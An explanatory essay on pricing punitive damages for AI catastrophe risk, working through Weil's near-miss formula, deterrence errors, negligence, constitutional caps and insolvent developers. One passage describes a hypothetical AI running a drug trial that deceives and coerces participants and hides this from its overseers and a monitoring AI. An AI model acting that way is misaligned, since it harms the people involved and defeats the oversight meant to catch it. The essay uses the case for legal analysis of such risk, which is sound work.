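# Setting punitive damages for AI catastrophe risk too high or too low

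## How a lawsuit over a small harm could price a catastrophe that did not happen

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation for the harm it caused. American courts mostly reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a draft due to appear in the Oregon Law Review as "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", Touro Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a new use for them. He argues that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the developer should pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the injury. The right sum is the probability of an event that has never happened, multiplied by a loss that is very hard to value. Juries will set it too high or too low, and the harm from their errors depends on the direction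 and size of the error.

### Damages and liability

Tort law covers most civil wrongs, such as car accidents and medical malpractice, but not breach of contract. A plaintiff who wins a tort suit normally receives compensatory damages, which in theory leave her as well off as if the injury had never happened. The prospect of paying damages also gives people a reason to be careful. A driver who expects to pay the full cost of any harm he causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

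Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to activities they class as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts to add training and deploying advanced AI to the list, because he thinks they consider too narrow a set of questions in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably owe nothing if someone broke through the model's guardrails and used it for a massive scam, even if the developer's own engineers had expected the guardrails to fail.

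Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks this understates what negligence law can cover. A court can treat the decision to release a model despite a substantial remaining risk as negligent in itself, and he finds that description more natural. The disagreement affects pricing because a developer that a jury clears of negligence pays no punitive damages either.

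### Losses that no judgment can reach

Whichever rule applies, compensation stops working once the harm is large enough. After extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. A somewhat smaller disaster might leave plaintiffs but no functioning courts. Even with working courts, a company whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt with most of the judgment unpaid. Legal economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages, so any harm beyond what it can pay for makes no difference to its finances.

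Insurance raises the limit, but current policies tend to top out around $10 billion, Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. His draft puts the line between insurable and uninsurable harm at $1 trillion. In the interview he preferred to start at the low end and let developers raise the line by proving they had more insurance. A company that had bought $100 billion of cover would face ordinary compensatory damages up to that amount, and only the risk of losses above it would count as uninsurable.

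Ramakrishnan illustrates the incentive problem with a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability it has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it and the riskier release earns more if nothing goes wrong. He takes this as a point in favour of negligence, under which extra precautions at least improve the odds that a jury will clear the company. This is a good argument for catastrophes that bankrupt a developer, but only if the courts survive to hear the case.

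### Weil's proposal and formula

Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, in cases where the harm is small enough for the developer to pay for. His main example, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting participants honestly. Instead of reporting this to its human overseers, it deceives and coerces people into joining, then hides what it has done from the people involved and from a second AI system that monitors it. The participants suffer severe side effects and sue. Nobody intended any of this, so the system was misaligned, meaning that it did not do what the people who deployed it wanted. They were lucky to find out this way, because a system with larger ambitions and more patience might have hidden the problem until it could do far more damage. They could not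 have been confident beforehand that this one would do so little harm. A case like this is a near-miss, a harm small enough for the developer to pay for but caused in a way that could have led to catastrophe.

In Weil's example, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

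*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) makes the standard economic case that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A firm held liable for only one in four of the injuries it causes should pay four times the damage each time. Weil's developer escapes liability for a different reason: nobody can collect after the catastrophe. The award also charges the developer for a harm that has not occurred.

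Where there are several plaintiffs, some injuries say more than others about the risk of catastrophe. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the total:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct: the probability of each uninsurable catastrophe times its cost, summed.
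- CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the defendant's conduct, so that CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, or how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If measures that halve the one also halve the other, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophe risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
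- EA is the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harms.

Suppose N is $100 million and two plaintiffs with equal injuries account for all the compensable harm. An AI system deceived the first, and the precautions that would have prevented this have an elasticity of 1. An ordinary software error injured the second, and the precautions that would have prevented it have an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so the first plaintiff receives about $83 million and the second about $17 million. The developer pays $100 million in all, mostly for the kind of failure that is relevant to catastrophic risk.

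Juries already estimate compensatory damages, but N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that technical experts test the model against specific routes to disaster. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it and the chance that it would do so if it were capable. Adding up the expected harm over the routes gives a lower bound on N, since the testers will not have thought of every route. Serious experts differ enormously on such probabilities, and Weil accepts that there may be no uniquely correct value. He asks the jury to choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached at the time of training or release, with the information the developer had or should have had.

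In the post with the formula, Weil writes that experts should not revise their probabilities in light of the near-miss, since nobody knew of it when the developer made its decision. But he acknowledged to Filan that the way a system failed can show what the developer knew or should have known. The two positions are compatible if the jury treats the failure only as evidence of what was knowable beforehand. Jurors who have just heard how the patients were hurt may find it hard to keep hindsight out of that judgment.

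The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal earlier, in *Foom Liability* on Overcoming Bias. He suggested that owners of AI systems face strict liability for near-misses, with a heavier penalty the closer the miss, plus extra punitive damages. The penalty would rise by a fixed rule with each danger sign present from a checklist. Weil finds the rule arbitrary and doubts that each sign is simply present or absent. Weil's formula targets the quantity of interest directly, but its inputs are harder to estimate.

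### The formula in round numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model after $1 million of safety work. The release has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, equivalent to roughly a million deaths at $10 million per life, the figure Filan says American regulators use. N is therefore $100 million. The release also has a 10% chance of causing a near-miss that does $10 million of harm, the same amount as in the clinical trial.

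The developer pays only if the near-miss happens, which has a 10% chance. For its expected payment to be $100 million, the punitive award must therefore be $1 billion. That is 100 times the compensatory damages, and this ratio is the risk multiplier. Dividing the catastrophe's $10 trillion in harm by 10,000 gives the same award, because the near-miss is 10,000 times as likely as the catastrophe. Both calculations assume that the victims sue and win, and that the developer has $1 billion to pay them.

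Weil's formula gives $1 billion only if CT is an expectation formed before the release. A 10% chance of $10 million of harm makes CT $1 million, and $100 million × 10/1 is $1 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT in practice means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That makes CT $10 million and the award $100 million. The developer pays this award only one time in ten, so it expects to pay $10 million, a tenth of the right amount. The clinical-trial example has the same problem. Its $2 billion award equals the whole of N, which is correct only if some such injury was certain from the start. If the chance had been 10%, the award would have to be $20 billion.

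The first reading fits Weil's purpose better. He says the formula gives developers no credit on punitive damages for precautions that reduce small harms but not the catastrophe risk. Suppose a developer halves the chance of a near-miss to 5% without making a catastrophe less likely. If CT is an expectation, the award doubles to $2 billion and the expected punitive bill stays at $100 million. If CT is the harm actually done, the expected bill halves, so the developer gets credit for the precaution. The two readings differ greatly for rare near-misses but little for systems that do many small harms with near certainty, because the expected and actual harm are about the same for those systems.

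The calibration factor, k, is the amount the developer expects to pay for uninsurable risk divided by N, the amount it should expect to pay. In the example, an award of $1 billion gives the correct k of 1. If juries would award $200 million, the developer expects to pay $20 million and k is 0.2. If they would award $3 billion, k is 3. Because k depends on the average award, it can be correct even when individual verdicts are far too high or too low. If half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $2 billion, k is still 1. Weil relies on this when he tells Filan that juries can be noisy so long as they have no systematic bias.

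Underdeterrence is when a developer takes too little care, or does too much risky activity, because it expects to pay less than the harm it risks. Overdeterrence is when a developer spends more on care than the care saves, or gives up worthwhile activity, because it expects to pay too much.

### Legal status

As of late 2026, no court or legislature appears to have adopted awards scaled to a catastrophe that did not happen. Existing doctrine makes such awards difficult, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in a case of AI harm, and because a multiplier of 100 would run into constitutional limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Weil argues that state courts could drop the malice requirement under their ordinary common-law powers. He still prefers legislation, because developers respond to the liability they expect and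 a statute would settle the rule before the first case. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which argues for government insurance instead, calls the scheme an "unprecedented application of punitive damages" that would need a major shift across all of tort law.

The first suits against chatbot developers are of a more familiar kind. Ramakrishnan describes the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. His estate alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him to do so and that the company rushed the product to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Punitive damages in such a case depend on how egregious the judge and jury find the company's conduct, not on the risk of a larger disaster.

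Legislators have mostly taken other approaches. California's S.B. 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps financial penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. An Illinois bill would shield developers from some suits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The survey *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* reports that Michigan legislators were considering punitive damages at the start of 2026, but for chatbot harm to minors.

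The closest thing to Weil's programme in bill form is the model legislation in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It would make frontier developers strictly liable only once a model had caused catastrophic harm, defined as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A near-miss that did $10 million of damage would normally fall below that threshold, leaving the victims with the claims they have today. The $10 trillion catastrophe would meet the threshold, but no developer could pay for the damage.

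## What a wrong award does to a developer's choices

In the worked example, a developer spent $1 million on safety work and released a model with $100 million of expected uninsurable harm. Suppose this harm is inversely proportional to safety spending, so that a developer who spends $x million leaves $100/x million of expected harm. Spending $5 million then leaves $20 million of expected harm, and spending $10 million leaves $10 million. The curve is only an illustration, but it is enough to show how a developer responds to awards that are too high or too low.

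### How much to spend on safety

Society bears both the cost of the safety work and the remaining risk, so the best outcome for society is the lowest value of x + 100/x. Economists usually set up accident problems this way. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, writes the sum as x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at care level x and h is the harm it does. Another dollar of safety work is worth spending as long as it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar, which in this example is true until x = 10, where the total is $20 million.

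The developer pays for all of its safety work, x, and expects to pay k times the expected harm, so it minimises x + 100k/x. The minimum is at x = 10√k, where the developer expects to pay 20√k in total. If k is 1, its choice is also best for society. The table is in millions of dollars, and social cost is safety spending plus expected harm.

| k | Safety spending | Expected uninsurable harm | Social cost | What the developer expects to bear |
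|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

Awards a hundred times too low cost society exactly as much as awards a hundred times too high. If awards are k times the correct amount, social cost is 10(√k + 1/√k) million dollars, which stays the same when k is replaced by 1/k. Moderate errors add little to social cost. If awards are double what they should be, the developer spends $14.1 million and social cost rises from $20 million to $21.2 million. If they are half what they should be, the developer spends $7.1 million and social cost is again $21.2 million.

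This equality holds when two awards are off by the same factor, but not when they are off by the same dollar amount. An award 90% below the correct figure (k = 0.1) raises social cost to $34.8 million, while an award 90% above it (k = 1.9) raises it only to $21 million. But a jury can't award less than zero, while there is no natural upper limit on what it can award.

### Whether to go ahead at all

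The first and last columns of the table diverge. At k = 100 the developer expects to bear $200 million, which may well lead it to cancel the project. So far the model has covered only the care level, or how carefully the developer does the work. The activity level, or how much of the work it does, if any, depends on the total bill.

Suppose a project is worth $30 million to the developer, before safety and liability costs, and $50 million to other people. With correct awards, the developer expects to pay $20 million in those costs, so it goes ahead and society gains $60 million. The developer's expected costs rise with k and reach $30 million at k = 2.25. Just below that point, the developer still goes ahead and spends $15 million on safety, leaving society only $1.7 million worse off than with correct awards. Just above it, the developer drops the project and society loses the $60 million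 gain. If only the developer had stood to gain, the loss would have been $10 million.

Low awards cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a project is worth $12 million, all of it to the developer. It should not go ahead, because even with the best care it costs society $20 million. At k = 1/4, however, the developer expects to bear only $10 million, made up of $5 million for safety and a quarter of the $20 million in expected harm, so it proceeds. The total cost is $25 million, and society loses $13 million. At k = 1/100 the loss is $89 million.

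Which mistake does more harm depends on the projects available to developers. Awards four times too high stop projects worth between $20 million and $40 million to the developer, while awards four times too low let through projects worth between $10 million and $20 million. When others would gain a lot, even a correct award can stop a good project, such as one worth $15 million to the developer and $50 million to everyone else. Whether courts should lower awards for that reason is a separate dispute.

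A wrong award can also change activity by degrees, through the product's price. In an example of Shavell's, a product costs $10 a unit to make, and a $2 precaution cuts the expected harm to strangers from $9 a unit to $3. A strictly liable firm in a competitive market takes the precaution and charges $15. Of five customers, who value the product at $40, $20, $17, $13 and $11, the first three buy it. If the firm expected to pay double the harm, it would charge $18, and the customer who values the product at $17 would not buy it, even though it costs society only $15. With no liability, the firm would skip the precaution and charge $10. All five customers would then buy, including three who value the product at less than its full cost of $19.

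### What the symmetry depends on

Awards that are too high and too low by the same ratio cost society the same amount on the assumption that doubling safety spending halves the risk. If doubling it cut the risk to a quarter, low awards would be the worse error. With an expected harm of 500/x², where x is safety spending and both are in millions of dollars, the best spending is still $10 million, but awards a hundred times too low cost society $95 million more than the best outcome, against $32 million for awards a hundred times too high. If doubling spending cut the risk by less than half, high awards would be the worse error. With an expected harm of 63/√x, the low error costs about $63 million and the high one about $190 million. Reasonable people could disagree about how effectively spending reduces AI catastrophe risk, since much of that risk may come from problems that no one yet knows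 how to fix at any price.

Precautions also tend to come in discrete levels, which makes small errors in the award harmless. In an example from Shavell, an accident does 100 units of harm. Without care, the chance of the accident is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%. Moderate care is best, with a total cost of 13. The injurer still chooses it if its liability is multiplied by any number between 0.6 and 1.5. Outside that range, society loses 2 if the award is too low and 1 if it is too high.

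The model also treats k as a constant proportion, but juries might err differently. Suppose they charge correctly for the risk but then add a flat sum, so that the developer expects to pay an extra $15 million whatever it spends on safety. It has no reason to change its safety spending, which stays at $10 million, but its total bill rises to $35 million and it drops the $30 million project. A flat error therefore affects only the activity level. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, make the general point that adding a constant to damages does not change the marginal incentive.

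The developer's beliefs matter as much as the jury's. Craswell (1999) notes in *Deterrence and Damages* that the probability of punishment that matters is the one the firm believes it faces. If a near-miss has a one in ten chance of happening but the developer thinks the chance is one in forty, k is 1/4 even if every jury gets the award exactly right.

### Errors that average out

Weil accepts noisy but unbiased juries only if their awards roughly track the risk. He pointed out to Filan that courts already award damages that are hard to measure, such as those for pain and suffering.

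A developer cannot adjust its safety work to features of a verdict that it cannot foresee. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about averages, it also treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 just like a certain bill of $10,000. In *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) conclude that accuracy has no social value to the extent that injurers don't know, when they choose their precautions, how much harm they might cause. *Information and the aim of adjudication* compares a court that charges every injurer the average harm with one that measures the actual harm at some expense. If injurers cannot foresee the difference, they act the same way under both and the expense is wasted. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* likewise finds that agents are indifferent to uncertainty about sanctions that comes from legally irrelevant factors, which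 would include the mood of a particular jury.

But Kaplow and Shavell also find that accuracy helps when injurers know something about the harm they are likely to do, and that it encourages those who don't know to find out. So the errors have to average out for each developer separately. Suppose one developer's expected harm is 196/x and another's is 4/x, and juries can't tell them apart and charge both as though it were 100/x. Each developer spends $10 million on care, although the first should spend $14 million and the second $2 million. Together they cost society $40 million instead of $32 million, and most of the waste is at the safer firm. The safer firm would also give up any project worth less than $20 million to it, although its projects cost society only $4 million when it takes the right amount of care. The awards are right on average, but they don't meet Weil's condition that awards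 track the risk.

Pure noise also stops being harmless when the developer can't pay the highest awards, because it then lowers the expected payment. If half of all juries award nothing and half award $2 billion, a developer with $1 billion expects to pay $500 million, half the average verdict, so k falls from 1 to 0.5. If every jury awarded exactly $1 billion, k would stay at 1.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Shavell points out that a risk-averse party is deterred more by a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability than by a certain $10,000 liability. A developer whose managers treat the risk as 50% worse than its expected value would behave as though k were 1.5 and spend $12.2 million on safety. Large companies with many shareholders have less reason to be risk-averse than a startup that one verdict could bankrupt, but the startup is also less able to pay. For a small developer, these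 two effects work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

### Spending on lawyers instead

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, raises a different objection in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. He expects courts' estimates of how strongly a small harm correlates with uninsurable risk to be ad hoc, to vary widely, and to leave out much of the available information. Punitive awards based on these estimates would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal", and developers might decide that a powerful legal team is a less risky investment than safety.

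In the model, at k = 1, the developer expects to bear $20 million, half for safety work and half for liability. To halve the liability through safety work alone, it would have to double its safety spending to $20 million. If a legal team costing $3 million could halve the expected award at every level of risk, the developer would hire the lawyers and cut its safety spending to $7.1 million. Its total cost would fall to $17.1 million, but social cost would rise from $20 million to $24.2 million. Legal fees account for $3 million of that increase, and reduced safety work accounts for the other $1.2 million.

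Noise alone doesn't produce this result, since a developer can't influence random error by spending money. Trout's argument also requires that good lawyers can more easily sway a jury that has little to guide it, which seems plausible. But the plaintiffs can hire good lawyers too, and a possible award of $1 billion should attract them. Kaplow and Shavell find that litigants generally gain by spending on the proof of damages and often spend more than is good for society. If both sides do so with equal success, k stays near 1 and the loss is mainly the fees. Safety suffers only if developers usually have more success than plaintiffs. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which is about uncertain legal standards in general, gives Trout some support. It argues that less uncertainty tends to make people more compliant, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance.

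Weil has at least a partial answer to the objection that liability gives developers only an indirect signal. He told Filan that the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't have to know which steps would make a system safe. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to work out what to fix. Trout would instead charge developers a fee before each training run, based on a survey of experts about particular disasters, so that they could see which risks were raising their fees. This would help a developer less if it already understood its own risks. Trout makes his objection in a few sentences and gives no evidence about how companies have responded to noisy liability, so it is best read as a reason to doubt that k will stay near 1.

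### The same error under strict liability and negligence

All of this assumes strict liability. Negligence responds to a wrong award quite differently, at least if everyone knows what the law requires.

Suppose a court will treat $10 million of safety work as reasonable care. A developer that spends this much pays no damages, while one that spends less pays k times the harm. The developer compares the $10 million with the $20√k million it would bear if negligent, and spends the $10 million as long as k is above 1/4. Even awards a hundred times too high don't make it overspend, because it never has to pay one. Craswell argues that under such a rule the penalty could in theory rise to infinity without overdeterring anyone, as long as those who comply are sure to pay nothing.

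Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguishes a price, which charges people for each unit of harm they do, from a sanction, which punishes them for crossing a line. According to Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary of the article, a person's costs under a sanction jump when they cross the line, so setting the standard correctly probably matters more than setting the penalty correctly. Punitive damages under strict liability are a price, so every error in their size changes behaviour.

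Under negligence, the damage comes from errors in the standard of care. If the court sets reasonable care at $5 million, the developer spends $5 million, and no award, however large, will make it spend more. If the court sets it at $30 million and awards are correct, the developer prefers to be negligent. It spends $10 million and expects to pay another $10 million, which happens to be the best result for society. At k = 4, negligence would cost it $40 million, so it complies and spends $30 million, which raises social cost to $33.3 million. High awards can therefore do harm when the standard is too strict, because they push developers to meet it.

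Negligence also does less to control whether a project happens. A developer that takes reasonable care bears only the $10 million for safety and none of the remaining $10 million of expected harm. It therefore goes ahead with the project worth $12 million in all, and society loses $8 million. It also goes ahead with the project worth $30 million to it and $50 million to others, no matter how wild the awards are. Shavell regards the first outcome, in which a project goes ahead at a net loss to society, as the main defect of negligence for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully. He says courts never hold firms liable for producing too much, because deciding the right amount would be like running a centrally planned economy. Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a model can be negligent in itself would partly fix this defect, but a court would then have to weigh the benefits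 of the release.

These results change when the standard is uncertain. In another of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and is the best level, while high care costs 5 and reduces the chance of a 100-unit accident only from 10% to 9%. Courts sometimes misjudge how careful the injurer was, and they are too lenient as often as they are too harsh. If an accident happens, an injurer who took moderate care has a 33% chance of liability, against 5% with high care. Its expected costs are 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care, so it takes too much care. If we multiply the damages in his example by k, the injurer chooses moderate care only when k is between 0.5 and about 0.7, so damages equal to the full harm are too high even though the courts have no bias.

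In *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, a companion to Craswell and Calfee (1984), Calfee and Craswell derive the general rule from two opposing effects. The chance of escaping liability weakens the incentive to take care, but extra care also improves that chance, which strengthens the incentive. Either effect can be larger. If p is the probability of liability at the best level of care, the familiar advice is to multiply damages by 1/p. Calfee and Craswell show that when a negligent defendant must pay for the whole harm, the best constant multiplier is always lower than 1/p and sometimes below 1.

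In the model, suppose a jury has a 50% chance of finding the developer negligent when it spends $10 million on safety, and that chance falls by five percentage points with each further $1 million. If the award is not doubled, the developer's expected payment in millions of dollars is 100/x − 5, where x is its safety spending in millions, so it spends the right amount, $10 million. If the court follows the familiar advice to double the award because the developer escapes half the time, the developer spends $14.1 million. That is too much because spending more also improves the developer's odds in court, and this incentive already makes up for the chance of escape.

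The standard of care under a negligence rule for advanced AI would probably be unclear. Weil told Filan that even the leading labs don't yet know how to build safe systems, so a jury can hardly know what reasonable care would have been. Shavell adds two problems that seem likely to arise with safety research. Under negligence, a company has no reason to take precautions that courts can't observe, whereas a strictly liable company takes every precaution that pays for itself. A company that starts to investigate a risk may also create the evidence that lets a court conclude it should have gone further. Weil's choice of strict liability avoids both problems, but it exposes the developer to every error in the award. Negligence protects developers from excessive awards only where the standard is clear, and a clear standard for frontier models seems a long way off.

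### The cost of suing

Lawsuits use up resources too, so the best award may not equal the harm. *The Welfare Implications of Costly Litigation in the Theory of Liability* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1986) gives two examples. In the first, an injurer can spend $100 to reduce a victim's loss from $700 to $500, but suing would cost the victim $1,000, so she never sues and the injurer takes no precaution. If the court adds $301 to her damages, she will sue over the larger loss but not the smaller one, so the injurer takes the precaution and nobody goes to court. In the second, the precaution costs $600, which is more than it saves, and suing costs $300. The victim now sues whatever the injurer does, and cutting her damages by $401 saves the cost of a lawsuit that would not make the injurer take the precaution.

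*Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002) separates two goals that these examples treat as one. The first is to make injurers bear the full social cost of their conduct, including the victims' legal costs. The multiplier that does this is always above 1, and a rough estimate from studies of American litigation puts it at about two for the tort system as a whole. The second goal is to minimise the total cost of injuries, precautions and lawsuits, which requires a lower multiplier. In the paper's example, a $20 precaution reduces the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. With lawsuits, the injurer takes the precaution and the total cost is $75.50. Without them, the injurer takes no precaution and the total is $75, so society is slightly better off if the court keeps damages low enough that nobody sues.

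Catastrophe risk is far from that case, because lawsuits could prevent harm that is very large compared with their cost. If a developer who faced no liability would spend $1 million on safety, social cost would be $101 million, compared with $20 million under correct awards. Lawsuits would have to cost more than $81 million per release, on average, for society to be better off without them. If one release in ten led to a suit, that would be $810 million per suit.

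Litigation costs matter more for their effect on how many people sue. Hylton and Miceli warn that if only one victim in ten sues, and a tenfold multiplier then persuades the rest to sue, injurers pay ten times too much. Weil's clinical trial example has a hundred injured participants and a punitive total of $2 billion. If a jury expected only ten of them to claim, it would need to award each $200 million to reach that total. Few people would pass up that much, and if all hundred claimed, the developer would owe $20 billion. A formula that assumes every victim will sue, as Weil's in effect does, makes the developer pay too little if some don't.

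## Why awards may come out too low

Victims who never sue are one reason k may fall below 1. Another is that American law would block the $1 billion award in the worked example, on two grounds.

### Recklessness and the limit on ratios

The Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to the rights of others. In practice, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks juries could find this in some AI cases. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a dangerous release by arguing that it had no way to make the model safer. He found no developer that had tried this defence, and all of them claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. That claim makes sense, because it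 is hard to show that a company with a record of safety work was reckless.

The recklessness test therefore works like a low standard of care. Suppose a jury would call the developer in the example reckless only if it spent less than $2 million on safety. The developer can then avoid punitive damages by spending exactly $2 million. That leaves $50 million of expected harm, so social cost is $52 million instead of $20 million.

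The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy due process. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

With a 9-to-1 cap, the punitive award for a $10 million near-miss can't exceed $90 million. If safety spending changes neither the 10% chance of the near-miss nor the harm it does, the developer expects to pay at most $9 million in punitive damages, however much it spends on safety. With the maximum award, it bears $10 million in all if it spends the minimum on safety, $1 million, and $19 million if it spends the right amount, $10 million. So it spends $1 million, and social cost is $101 million.

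A cap far below 100 to 1 would still be high enough to preserve the correct incentives. A developer that spends $10 million on safety leaves $10 million of expected harm, for which the correct award is $100 million, or ten times the compensation. Larger awards are needed to deter developers from spending less. A developer with correct incentives bears $20 million in total, so one that spends $1 million must expect to pay at least $19 million in punitive damages, which requires an award of $190 million. In this example, any cap below 19 to 1 reduces safety spending to the minimum, and a higher cap has no effect on it.

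The result is milder if safety work also makes near-misses rarer. If doubling safety spending halved the chance of a near-miss, a 9-to-1 cap would have the same effect as a k of 0.09. The developer would spend $3 million, and social cost would be $36.3 million.

The limit has exceptions. The State Farm opinion allows a higher ratio when a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss, but it adds that when compensation is substantial, as $10 million surely is, the limit may be as low as 1 to 1. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, and the lead opinion relied partly on the harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. That opinion quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, which is a near-miss in Weil's sense.

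But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the lawsuit. If a hundred plaintiffs had each faced a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a life worth $10 million, their expected loss would total $10,000. The legislation that Weil prefers could remove the recklessness requirement but not a constitutional limit. It might loosen that limit, though, because courts also compare punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

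### Developers that cannot pay

A developer's assets cap its liability much as a legal ratio does. In the example, the threshold is again $190 million. A developer with less than that expects to lose less than $19 million, so it spends the minimum on safety.

Ramakrishnan's developer, which has no reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $5 trillion one, is an extreme case of the same problem. His argument for negligence also uses a more detailed example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets risks a catastrophe that would do $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds each regime's cost to society and the cost a strictly liable developer would expect to bear, in millions of dollars.

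| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Social cost | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society is best off with the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Negligence improves that choice if a jury would clear any developer with at least the advanced regime, because the developer would then pay $50 million for the advanced regime rather than bear $60 million with the basic one. But if the jury would clear only a developer with the comprehensive regime, the developer would stay with the basic one, because it would have to spend an extra $190 million to escape an expected loss of $50 million.

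Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stricter regimes, and that the strength of this incentive depends on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. By his own numbers, the incentive also can never exceed what the developer expects to lose, so negligence helps when the extra precaution costs little compared with that loss.

The same reasoning applies to the 9-to-1 cap. Suppose courts imposed punitive damages only on developers that had spent less than $9 million on safety. The developer in the running example would spend the $9 million, because spending the minimum would leave it bearing $10 million. Social cost would be $20.1 million, which is close to the best possible. Under strict liability, the same $90 million cap produces a social cost of $101 million. This result assumes a clear and roughly correct standard of care,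 which courts don't yet have for frontier models.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the firm's leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyers lose that argument, and businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks, make more of the decisions. A strictly liable company still saves money by preventing accidents it can pay for, so this matters mainly for the largest accidents.

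How many developers lack the money to pay an award depends on its size. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a sudden liability of $20 billion, most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI risks, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising money from investors.

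Those judgements rest on finances from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. By August 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The largest developers could now probably pay a near-miss award of a few billion dollars, though a small company still could not.

No developer could pay for the catastrophe itself. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion in damage. Weil's scheme therefore depends on near-misses happening often enough.

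### Near-misses that never come

In Weil's formula, CT is the total compensable harm. If juries take it to mean the harm actually done, k equals the chance of a near-miss. If that chance is 10%, the developer spends $3.2 million on safety and social cost is $34.8 million. If it is 1%, the developer spends the minimum and social cost is $101 million.

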